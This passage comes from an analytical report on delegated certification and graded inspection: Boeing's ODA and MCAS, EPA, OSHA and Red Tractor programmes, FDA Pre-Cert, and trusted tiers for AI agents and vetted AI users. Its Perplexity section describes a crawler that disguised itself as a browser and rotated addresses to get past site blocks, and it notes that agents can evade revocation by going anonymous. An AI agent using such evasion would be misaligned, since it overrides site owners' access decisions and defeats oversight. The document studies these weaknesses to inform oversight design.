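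Boeing also had no legal duty to share the simulator result, and the committee accepts that representatives did not always break FAA rules when they failed to report something. An auditor checking Boeing's conduct against the written rules might have found little wrong with some of the most dangerous omissions. A regulator that delegates inspections needs a rule about what inspectors must report, including unresolved doubts.

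### Whom the representatives worked for

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure" while 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The survey cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed, and people who had felt it may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

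The MCAS case suggests that stricter vetting of individuals would have had limited effect. The representative who asked about the sensor had recognised a fault that later contributed to two crashes, and raised it inside Boeing. Telling the FAA would have created trouble for the company that paid the representative's salary, on a project whose managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

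The FAA had tried to deal with this conflict before. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement investigations, some involving representatives who had acted for Boeing when they should have acted for the FAA. Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. It faced up to $24 million more in penalties over the next five years. In 2019, the Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties.

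Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so the full $36 million would have been about 0.2% of one year's profit. The FAA's stronger threat was to take away Boeing's authority, but it did not have the staff to do the certification work itself.

### Too few engineers to oversee Boeing

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, according to a review of the 737 MAX certification that the FAA commissioned from a group of aviation authorities. Its 24 engineers, only six of them senior, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 each. The inspector general's figures were slightly lower, at 42 employees and 23 engineers. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated.

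In the two-group inspection model, demotion deters a firm only if the regulator can then inspect that firm closely. The FAA could not plausibly have replaced 1,500 people with 24, so Boeing's authority was hard to revoke however badly its representatives performed.

FAA inspectors and engineers also lacked the guidance and data to focus their oversight on the greatest risks, according to a 2015 report by the inspector general, which found that many of the problems they identified were minor, such as paperwork errors. In 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA still had not introduced a risk-based approach to overseeing ODA.

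Three unions representing FAA employees had warned about this in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX. The FAA planned to reduce its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and to rely more on audits after approval. The unions thought these audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that many aircraft with the same fault could be carrying passengers by the time an audit found it. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the two crashes fit their argument well.

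More engineers would not have helped where FAA managers overruled them. The House committee describes two cases in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, over the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA aviation safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns. Among those in the aircraft certification service, 54% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately.

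### How far delegation was to blame

From 2010 to 2018, with ODA fully in operation throughout, American airlines had one passenger death. This is good evidence that delegation did not make flying dangerous in general. But airlines were still flying many aircraft that the FAA had certified before ODA began, and a serious design fault can stay hidden for years before it kills anyone. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

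The committee's two leading Republicans did not join its report. According to AJOT, a trade publication, they read the inspector general's timeline as showing that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time but had based decisions on assumptions that needed another look. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. The Democratic staff agreed that the aircraft had complied with the rules, but thought the rules needed repair because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

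The inspector general also faulted the FAA's guidance for not properly covering new technology in old aircraft models, so delegation was not the only weakness. An FAA engineer who assessed MCAS as a small addition to Speed Trim might have missed the danger too. But an FAA engineer who knew about the 10-second response in the simulator would not have had Boeing as an employer to protect. Delegation probably did most of its harm by keeping information from the FAA, and it may have done less harm to the quality of the engineering checks.

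The committee investigated only Boeing's ODA. Its findings do not show whether other manufacturers' representatives face similar pressure.

### The 2020 reforms and the door-plug accident

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, the act required the FAA to set a standard for manufacturers' safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. The act also required a panel of experts to review manufacturers' safety culture and their ability to make the decisions delegated to them.

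The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The inspector general's website lists two as still open, including one to update the rules for introducing new technology into existing models. The FAA's independence was still in question while it prepared to let the 737 MAX fly again. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

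The expert panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews before publishing its review in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees, including members of the ODA unit, doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. Boeing's written safety procedures followed international standards, but they were complex, kept changing and confused employees. Assessors who certify organisations as well run could miss similar problems if they rely on documents.

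Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its ODA unit. The FAA's expert panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the agency accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

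On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. Nobody was sitting in the nearest seat on the plane, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, and the pilots landed safely. Senator Ted Cruz, citing accident investigators, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that a Boeing employee had opened the plug at the factory and forgotten to put the bolts back (*FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing*, 2025).

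Unlike MCAS, which was a design fault, the missing bolts were a fault in how Boeing built one aircraft. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and Boeing delivered this aircraft only a few months before the accident, so the FAA must have issued its certificate itself. Delegating this last step of certification therefore cannot explain the fault, and taking the step away from Boeing did not ensure that anyone noticed the bolts were missing.

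At the hearing, Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said that its approach had been "too hands off, too focused on paperwork audits, and not focused enough on inspections". Senator Maria Cantwell noted that the agency had carried out 298 audits of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems in 2022 and 2023. A special audit after the accident still found 97 failures to meet FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, according to news reports she cited. The number of audits was therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone was watching the factories.

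The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories, ordered Boeing to produce an improvement plan within 90 days and limited 737 MAX production. Walsh's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* puts the limit at 38 aircraft a month. An overseer with few staff can limit production more easily than it can revoke a manufacturer's delegated authority. A limit costs the manufacturer money every month and gives the FAA fewer aircraft to check, whereas revoking Boeing's authority would give the FAA more work.

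### Returning authority in stages

The FAA took back only part of Boeing's authority. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. Boeing kept the rest of its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

On 29 September 2025, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the agency announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA, 2026). It returned full authority to Boeing to issue these certificates for both models from 20 July.

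Regulators rarely run a comparison this good, and European customs services have nothing like it for certified traders. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in different weeks, but for aircraft from the same factories during the same months, so any general improvement in workmanship would have affected both sets of weeks. If Boeing's representatives had overlooked defects that FAA inspectors usually catch, there should have been fewer findings in Boeing's weeks.

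That last inference depends on what the FAA counted as a finding, which its announcement doesn't define. If findings were defects discovered at the final inspection, similar numbers suggest that the FAA and Boeing's representatives inspected about equally well. If they were defects that FAA inspectors saw elsewhere in the factory, similar numbers show that Boeing's workers built aircraft equally well in both kinds of week, but are weak evidence of how strict its representatives were. The announcement also doesn't give the number of findings or aircraft.

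The comparison also works much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft averaging five minor defects each. If FAA inspectors found every defect and Boeing's representatives missed a fifth, the totals would be about 1,000 and 800, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce.

Suppose that one aircraft in 100 has a serious defect, and that FAA inspectors find all the defects while Boeing's representatives find half. On average, the FAA would find two and Boeing one. But with numbers this small, Boeing would find at least as many as the FAA about 39% of the time. Similar findings would therefore be poor evidence of how well Boeing's representatives find the defects most likely to cause a crash.

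Boeing also knew in which weeks its own representatives would do the inspections and that the return of its authority depended on the results, so its managers had good reason to give the representatives time and support. The trial can therefore show that Boeing can inspect as well as the FAA, but it is weaker evidence of how Boeing will behave after the trial if deliveries run late. Boeing could in principle also have timed aircraft with problems to be ready in particular weeks, although nothing in the FAA's statements suggests that it did.

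Even a flawless trial would have covered only the final step, issuing airworthiness certificates. No inspector would have refused a certificate over MCAS, because it was part of the approved design. Matching the FAA is also a modest standard, since the agency had certified the aircraft with the missing bolts.

The FAA could easily close some of these gaps. Its inspectors could re-examine a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had already passed, without telling the representatives in advance which ones. The FAA could also have kept one randomly chosen week in ten for itself, so that it could go on comparing results after July. Instead, it says it will continue its inspections, audits and monitoring of Boeing's production, and will watch the company's safety culture. Any scheme that promotes AI agents in stages could use the same random checks.

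### The overseer's own capacity

The FAA's main argument for letting Boeing issue the certificates again is that its own inspectors can do more good elsewhere. Under the alternating-week arrangement, it planned to have more of them observe critical stages of assembly, study trends and check that mechanics followed the approved design. This is the selection argument for lighter inspection, applied to the stages of production. The door-plug accident supports it, since an inspector present when the employee closed the plug would have been more likely to notice the missing bolts than one who saw the finished aircraft.

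But the argument assumes that the FAA has enough skilled inspectors and uses them well, which a February 2026 audit gives reason to doubt. The inspector general found that the FAA's travel budget, inspector numbers and workforce planning were "insufficient to oversee safety risks" in United Airlines' maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Although the audit did not concern Boeing's ODA, it examined the FAA in a similar role, overseeing a company that does most of the safety work itself.

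A third of the posts in the FAA office responsible for United were vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*, and inspectors had trouble accessing some of the airline's safety data. Yamat (2026) adds that staff turnover was high. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA had two inspectors to oversee United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and that one of them was due to retire this year.

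The FAA was short of inspectors and sometimes carried out inspections by video or other remote means when it should have postponed them until someone could attend, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Remote inspections keep the official audit rate up, but each one is less likely to find a violation, which weakens deterrence. If a regulator reports only how many inspections it completed, the public and perhaps the regulator itself will not see this loss.

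Delegation makes a shortage of engineers at the regulator easier to overlook. If an authority that does all its own certification work loses a third of its engineers, approvals slow down and manufacturers complain. But approvals continue at the usual pace when the manufacturer does the work, and the shortage may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Congress could guard against this by limiting how much work the FAA may delegate to a company, based on how many qualified people the agency has to check it.

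## Workplaces, factories, farms and software firms certified as well run

Customs services certify traders mainly on their record and competence. Some regulators have tried to certify something closer to disposition, namely whether an organisation manages itself well or has a culture of taking care when nobody is watching. Four such programmes covered American factories, American workplaces, British farms and medical software developers.

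A certificate like this helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors only if certified organisations behave better than others, as measured by independent checks. Psychologists who design hiring tests call this predictive validity. A hiring test has it if applicants who score well later do the job well, regardless of how sensible the questions look.

### Performance Track

The EPA launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 to reward factories and other facilities that did more for the environment than the law required. It admitted 783 of them before closing the programme in 2009. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports several years of partly EPA-funded research on the programme.

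An applicant needed an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking and reducing its effects on the environment. It could not have a criminal conviction for an environmental offence in the previous five years or a significant civil violation in the previous three. It had to keep its neighbours informed, show two past improvements and promise four more that went beyond the law, in areas such as energy use, waste or noise.

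The EPA judged applicants from a 29-page form. Nobody visited a facility before it was admitted, and officials made only about 250 visits over the life of the programme, fewer than one for every three members. Until 2004, a facility could audit its own management system. Applicants also chose their own targets, and the EPA said only that these should be "significant".

In return, the EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections, and by September 2006 fifteen states had agreed to do the same, some with conditions. Other states had a reason not to agree, because the EPA judged their agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out. Members could also file some air-pollution reports less often and store hazardous waste for two or three times the usual period.

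This relief was worth little. Using an EPA estimate, Coglianese and Nash put the average saving at about $1,350 a year per facility. In a 2006 survey, regulatory benefits ranked last among twelve reasons for joining. A facility would be unlikely to give up a profitable violation to keep such a small benefit, but it might to keep the public recognition that came with membership.

The relief can't have freed many inspectors either. In 2005, only 47% of members held a major permit under the main air, water and waste laws, and when the programme ended, 37 members were post offices. Running the programme took about 18 staff at headquarters and the equivalent of 15 more in the regions.

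The EPA's Office of Inspector General (2007), in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*, found no clear plan linking the programme's activities to its goals and no measures of whether it achieved them. According to Coglianese and Nash, the inspector general also found that only two of the 30 members it assessed had met all their targets within three years. The EPA replied that the 30 members had met more than half of their targets overall, and that many of the targets were deliberately ambitious.

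Both figures can describe the same performance. A facility that sets four targets and has an even chance of meeting each one will meet all four about 6% of the time, or about two times in 30.

A facility can also meet its targets and still pollute more than others. In a random sample of 40 members, the inspector general found that most released less toxic material than the average for their industry, but some did worse than their peers. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, had already named 14 members that appeared to have broken federal environmental laws at least six times in three years.

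Coglianese and Nash compared members with applicants that the EPA had turned away. Members tended to release less toxic material, so the screening did distinguish between the two groups to some extent. But when Coglianese and Nash weighted the releases by the risk to people nearby, members tended to be more dangerous than non-members. The second result may reflect the plants' size and location as much as how well their managers ran them.

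Coglianese and Nash also studied five matched pairs of facilities and surveyed a much larger number. Members performed decently, but there was little evidence that they did better than similar facilities in the same industry. They stood out mainly in how much they valued government recognition and how readily they dealt with officials and neighbours, and Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts". One would expect roughly this result from an entry test based on a form and a plan for community outreach. Applying also carried little risk, unlike disclosing one's own violations to the authority that can punish them.

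The EPA had planned a second, more demanding tier and might have learned more from it. It dropped the idea, partly because some officials thought a higher tier would suggest that existing members, whom the agency had praised highly, were not really at the top.

Lisa Jackson closed the programme soon after she became head of the EPA in 2009. A few months earlier she had told the Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". At least 15 states still ran very similar programmes when Coglianese and Nash published their study.

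### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The EPA modelled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), an older scheme with a much tougher entry test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, started VPP in 1982. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) counted 2,174 member sites, with more than 885,000 workers, at the end of 2008.

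To join, a site must have had a working safety system for at least a year, with committed managers, thorough hazard analysis, controls to prevent hazards and staff training. Its injury and illness rates must be below its industry's average, and OSHA must not have cited it for a wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days at the site interviewing workers and managers, walking through the premises and checking injury records. Some reviewers are volunteers from other member sites and may be lenient.

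OSHA exempts members from routine inspections. It still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint, and it reviews sites in Star, the top category, every three to five years.

The GAO looked at the 30 member sites where 32 workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five left voluntarily, and OSHA put another five on a year's probation. OSHA had not yet reviewed three because its investigations were unfinished. The other 17 stayed in the program until their next scheduled review. One of those 17 had three fatal accidents in five years. Another received ten citations related to a death, seven of them for serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury records, and remained a Star site.

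The deaths alone do not show that members were dangerous. The GAO's figures for the number and size of sites suggest that they employed at least 500,000 people on average over the period, which means about one death a year per 100,000 workers. Nationwide, more than 5,800 workers died of injuries in 2007, or roughly four or five per 100,000. The comparison is crude, because members came from a different mix of industries and the regional offices may have missed some deaths. OSHA's response to the deaths is the more serious problem. Its rules required regional offices to consider whether each site should remain a member, but the programme's files contained no record that they had done so.

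OSHA said that members' injury rates were typically about 50% below average. In 2007, however, 12% of member sites had a three-year average rate above their industry's, and one site reported a rate of 10.0 against an industry average of 2.4. Still, if membership were unrelated to safety, one would expect far more than 12% of sites to be above average, perhaps close to half.

Members reported those rates themselves. When the GAO compared them with what OSHA's reviewers had found on site for the same periods, the figures differed at 35% of the sampled sites with available data. One site had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, the reviewers had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not check the rates properly. Some employees told the GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not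 to report injuries, so a low rate could reflect unreported injuries rather than a safe site.

OSHA also wanted the programme to grow, which gave it little reason to look for grounds to expel members. It gave its regions targets for new members, such as 285 in 2007, and in 2008 made the injury requirement easier to meet. Until then, sites had needed a three-year average injury rate below the latest industry average. After the change, they could compare their latest rates with the industry average from whichever of the last three years suited them best.

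Nobody had reliably measured whether membership made sites safer. OSHA paid the polling company Gallup to find out, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire, and Gallup did not verify their answers or allow for other influences on injury rates.

The US Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, responded to the GAO by announcing an evaluation of the programme. In *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, Barab (2009) then ordered regional officials to fix the weaknesses. The programme survived the kind of criticism that helped to end Performance Track. Coglianese and Nash quote Barab telling Congress in 2012 that the programme's members were "the best of the best", and they report that it had 2,339 sites in October 2013, more than at the time of the audit.

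### Red Tractor

Red Tractor is a British label for food from farms that meet its standards. Private certification bodies inspect the farms, and some public regulators then inspect certified farms less often, a policy known as earned recognition.

The Food Standards Agency says in *Earned Recognition* that it has reduced inspections for compliant members of approved schemes since 2006 for growing crops and raising animals, since 2011 for dairy hygiene and since 2014 for animal feed. Its agreement with Red Tractor (Food Standards Agency, 2024) covers all three areas.

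Official inspections can become much less frequent. Red Tractor quotes a dairy farmer in West Sussex who remembers "bi-annual" hygiene inspections and now gets one every ten years. That is a cut of 80% if the old visits came every two years, and 95% if they came twice a year. This is one farmer's account in promotional material, so it doesn't establish the official rate. But if official visits are ten years apart, they will almost always miss an offence that lasts a few months, and detection will depend almost entirely on the private inspections.

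The UK government's *Earned recognition plan* (2013) required private inspections to be "demonstrably robust" and independent, and left enforcement with the public regulators. It added that the policy would not necessarily reduce the total number of farm inspections, because regulators could use the time saved to visit riskier farms. This reasoning depends on assured farms being less risky.

For pollution, the Environment Agency found the opposite in a 2020 report. Of the Red Tractor farms it inspected between 2014 and 2019, 26% broke environmental rules, compared with 19% of other farms, according to Farmers Weekly's *Red Tractor hits back after pollution claims*. The figures became public after The Times made a freedom of information request. Red Tractor rejected the newspaper's claim that its members were more likely to pollute.

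The agency inspected about 500 farms a year, or around 3,000 over the six years, so the gap of seven percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the agency visited assured farms mainly when it already suspected a problem, those farms would be worse than assured farms in general. Assured farms may also be larger or keep more livestock, and so have more waste to manage. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Red Tractor's members pollute more than comparable farms.

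They are better evidence against using the label to direct inspectors. If the agency split 500 visits equally between assured farms and others, it would expect to find about 113 farms breaking the rules. If it made 50 visits to assured farms and 450 to the others, it would expect to find about 99. This is the opposite of what the selection argument for lighter inspection predicts, at least among the kinds of farm that the agency chose to visit.

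River Action, which campaigns against river pollution, counts breaches in 4,353 of 7,353 inspections of Red Tractor farms, or 59%. Without the rate for other farms, this doesn't show whether the label predicts compliance. The gap between 59% and 26% suggests that the two counts used different definitions of a breach or covered different inspections.

One likely reason for the poor result is that a farm that follows one kind of rule may still break another. For example, a farmer can keep a spotless milking parlour but let slurry run into a stream. The food regulator relies on certificates for food and feed hygiene, and the Environment Agency's figures do not show whether they are reliable for that purpose. Red Tractor's inspectors see some pollution risks, and Red Tractor says it reports high-risk problems to the Environment Agency. It has also been asking for a data-sharing arrangement with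 the agency.

The Environment Agency does inspect some farms less often, but only if they have complied well with the same environmental permits that inspectors will check. Under its *Pig and Poultry Assurance Scheme*, the agency visits these farms once every three years, and a private certification body inspects them in each of the other two. The farms save about £940 a year in charges, and they do not need to belong to Red Tractor or any other assurance scheme to join. The agency's inspectors return often enough to notice if the private ones have become lenient.

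### The Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. This kind of review suits software badly because developers keep changing it. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could vet a developer once and then review each of its products more lightly.

The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes the entry test, the Excellence Appraisal, which covered twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, testing and maintenance. Officials spoke to the developer's engineers, clinical experts, customer service staff and others, in person or remotely. They also collected 250 measures that developers use to monitor themselves, such as counts of complaints, defects and withdrawn updates.

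The officials found that these measures revealed more than a developer's written procedures did. Some developers could show that they followed a documented process. More mature ones could show that they monitored the results, and the most mature could name specific changes they had made as a result. Such changes are the hardest evidence to fake, because a developer has to produce a real problem and a real correction. Written procedures alone prove less, as the FAA's expert panel found at Boeing.

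During the pilot, the FDA put every product through the normal review process and compared the outcome with a mock file based on the appraisal. Reviewers found a medium-length summary of an appraisal the least useful, because it left them with more questions than answers. They wanted either a short statement that the developer had passed or a full report they could examine.

The pilot ended in 2022, largely for legal reasons. The FDA limited it to nine developers because American law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to products on the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market, and few products qualified. Any special rules it set for a participant's product would also have applied to equivalent products from developers it had never appraised. The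 FDA concluded that it would need a new law. At least one expert had warned it of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

A new law would not have solved the main practical problem. The FDA found that appraising a developer could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these reviews were especially valuable for riskier or novel ones. It could not yet identify even a set of low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A developer can follow a good process at every step and still base an app on a mistaken medical theory.

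The FDA still thought that appraisals could save work. Developers describe many of the same processes in every application, so officials could check those once and spend each product review on what is specific to that product. This use of a certificate is more modest than the one the pilot set out to test, but probably safer.

The pilot did not establish whether a good appraisal predicts safe software. The FDA assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe and effective products, and did not test this by tracking the products of both high-scoring and low-scoring developers. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to guide decisions. All nine participants had also volunteered, so probably few had something to hide.

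### Did the certificates predict conduct?

As with certified traders, a fair comparison needs equally thorough random inspections of certified and uncertified organisations. The EPA, OSHA and the FDA did not carry these out, and the Environment Agency's figures seem to come from its ordinary inspections. The available evidence is mildly favourable for VPP, but only if one trusts what members reported. It shows no clear advantage for Performance Track's members over similar facilities, and it is unfavourable for Red Tractor on pollution.

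The test can require relatively few inspections when violations are common. The table assumes that certified organisations break a rule half as often as others, and shows roughly how many random inspections a regulator needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Violation rate, uncertified | Violation rate, certified | Inspections needed in each group |
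|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

OSHA managed 1,543 member sites directly in 2008, and state agencies managed the rest. If OSHA had inspected 50 of these 1,543 sites at random each year, along with 50 similar sites outside the programme, it would have had enough results for the first row after four years. Instead, it exempted members from the routine inspections that could have supplied this evidence. A regulator that exempts members completely cannot find out whether they deserve the exemption, which is a reason to keep a minimum rate of inspection even where members have little temptation to cheat.

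The Environment Agency was better placed to confirm a difference between the groups. It would have needed about 550 random inspections in each group, a little over two years of its farm visits, to confirm a gap as large as 26% versus 19%.

Inspectors also have to measure something other than what got the organisation certified. OSHA admitted sites with low reported injury rates and then treated low reported rates as proof of success, so hiding injuries would have helped a site both get in and look successful. Faulty machine guards or blocked fire exits would have been a better measure, because an inspector can see them without relying on the site's records.

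Most programmes of this kind are too small to detect the effect in the last row of the table. OSHA's had about 2,000 member sites, far too few to show whether membership halves the chance of a rare disaster. A regulator with so few members can compare only the more common faults that sometimes lead to disasters, and has to assume that an organisation that avoids those faults will also avoid disasters.

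## AI agents and users who already get lighter treatment

Some AI agents are already allowed through checks that stop other software, and some people can get an AI model to do things it refuses to do for everyone else. Private companies, including card networks, AI laboratories and firms that filter web traffic, grant most of this lighter treatment. Lawmakers have been more cautious. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but only after removing the strong legal protection that earlier drafts gave certified AI.

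### Verified bots and signed agents

Many websites pay a company such as Cloudflare to filter automated traffic. Cloudflare's network sits between a website and its visitors, and can block a suspicious visitor or make it prove that it is human. Bots on Cloudflare's verified list, such as search engines' crawlers, usually skip these checks. To join the list, a bot's operator explains what the bot is for and gives Cloudflare a way to recognise it, such as the network addresses it uses. Cloudflare also expects the bot to obey robots.txt, a file that sets out which of a website's pages bots may visit. A website's owner can still block a verified bot.

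In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for signed agents, which act for individual users. The category relies on a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public one. The signature works only on that website and soon expires, which limits what an impostor could do with a copy.

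A valid signature shows who sent the request, but not how the agent will behave. Sometimes it doesn't identify the operator either. Browserbase, one of the first services in the new category, runs browsers for other companies' software, so its signature identifies Browserbase and not the customer.

Card networks have a similar problem, because a shop's fraud filters may mistake a shopping agent for an attack. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature. Visa approves agents, which then sign their requests so that a shop can recognise them and tell whether they are browsing or paying. Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers agents and issues tokens that they use in place of a card number, within limits the cardholder has agreed to. Shops can let recognised agents through their filters, and the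 network can cut an agent off by withdrawing its approval or cancelling its tokens.

Such credentials can set narrow limits. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example from MolTrust, the company behind the paper. The credential lets an agent place orders at one shop but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages. It caps the value of each transaction, allows up to 20 an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and expires after three months. It also includes an address for checking whether the issuer has revoked it. If that address does not respond, the system treats the check as failed, so nobody can keep using a revoked credential by blocking the lookup.

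These limits control what an agent is allowed to do, whatever its disposition. MolTrust comes closer to judging conduct with a trust score, which it calculates from transaction records signed by both sides. But in the hospital example, only the patient's agent and the hospital would sign the record of a spare booking, not the patient who found the calendar full. The score could therefore stay high even if the agent regularly harmed other patients.

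Cost may partly explain why these schemes concentrate on identity. Kroehl cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots made 165 million transactions worth $50 million, or about 30 cents each. Having a person inspect a transaction that small would usually cost more than the transaction is worth, whereas software can check a signature almost for free. Everything else in a certified tier also depends on identity, because a regulator can't keep a record on an agent or revoke its status if the agent can come back under another name.

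### Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity

A company can lose verified status because of its conduct. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its verified bots after website owners complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had blocked its crawlers.

Cloudflare created new websites that no search engine had listed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. It then asked Perplexity's search service about the sites and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, another crawler visited, presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and changing its network addresses repeatedly. Cloudflare put the undeclared crawler's traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped crawling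 when a site disallowed it.

A Perplexity spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch and denied that the crawler it named belonged to the company. The company later said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed Browserbase's traffic to Perplexity, which sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. It also argued that when a system fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, the system is acting as that user's assistant and should not face the rules for crawlers that collect pages in bulk.

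The decoy websites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to visit, since the answers could hardly have come from anywhere else. They are weaker evidence for the estimate of millions of requests a day, which depends on how Cloudflare attributed traffic across the web. Perplexity's second argument is serious, because robots.txt dates from long before people sent agents to read pages for them. But it doesn't explain why an assistant would need to look like an ordinary browser.

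Cloudflare, which sells tools that block such crawlers, investigated the case, decided it and announced the result. Perplexity had no independent body to appeal to. Still, Cloudflare's method was a sound way to audit conduct, because Perplexity could not easily have recognised the decoys as a test. An authority could similarly set up decoy appointment calendars to see which agents hold spare slots.

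The case also shows that revoking verified status affects only traffic sent under the operator's own name. An operator that can send the same requests anonymously can still get in, so Cloudflare also had to add rules to detect and block the hidden crawler. In terms of the two-group inspection model, the threat of demotion to the heavily inspected group is weak if an operator can leave that group by not identifying itself.

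### Vetted users of AI models

AI laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters to catch those that get through. In cybersecurity, these restrictions also hinder legitimate work, because an engineer looking for a flaw in her own company's software asks much the same questions as someone who wants to break into it. Laboratories have therefore started to vet users and loosen the restrictions for those they approve.

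OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for whole teams, and some researchers could apply by invitation for more permissive access. If filters flagged other users' requests as risky, OpenAI redirected those requests to a less capable model. In April it expanded the programme and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

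The AI company Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026, it blocked high-risk security requests by default and invited professionals to apply to a Cyber Verification Program.

These programmes look at who the user is, where they work and what they want the model for. That is more than a signature shows, but it is closer to a PreCheck background check than to evidence of how the user is inclined to act. A security tester with a real employer and a clean record could still sell a flaw to criminals. As in RAND's model of airport screening, the risk depends on how many bad actors apply and how many the vetting catches. Having to give a name probably discourages some bad actors from applying.

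The laboratories relax their models' refusals for approved users, but not their rules on use. These users still may not attack a system without its owner's permission. Each laboratory alone decides who qualifies and can withdraw access under its terms of service. The laboratories do not seem to regularly publish how many users they have rejected or removed, so outsiders can't judge how strict the vetting is.

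An approved AI user gets more freedom but may have to accept closer monitoring, whereas a certified trader in customs gets fewer inspections. OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits for customers who don't let it retain their data. The EU's Trust and Check traders must also accept monitoring, by opening their electronic records to customs. But monitoring works less well for AI, because the records may not show whether a use is legitimate. The commands for testing a bank's defences look the same whether or not the bank has hired the tester, so a laboratory would sometimes have to ask for the contract.

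### California's laws on AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. Neither law reduces inspections.

SB 813 mostly concerns who may check AI. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, a designation for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account failures such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

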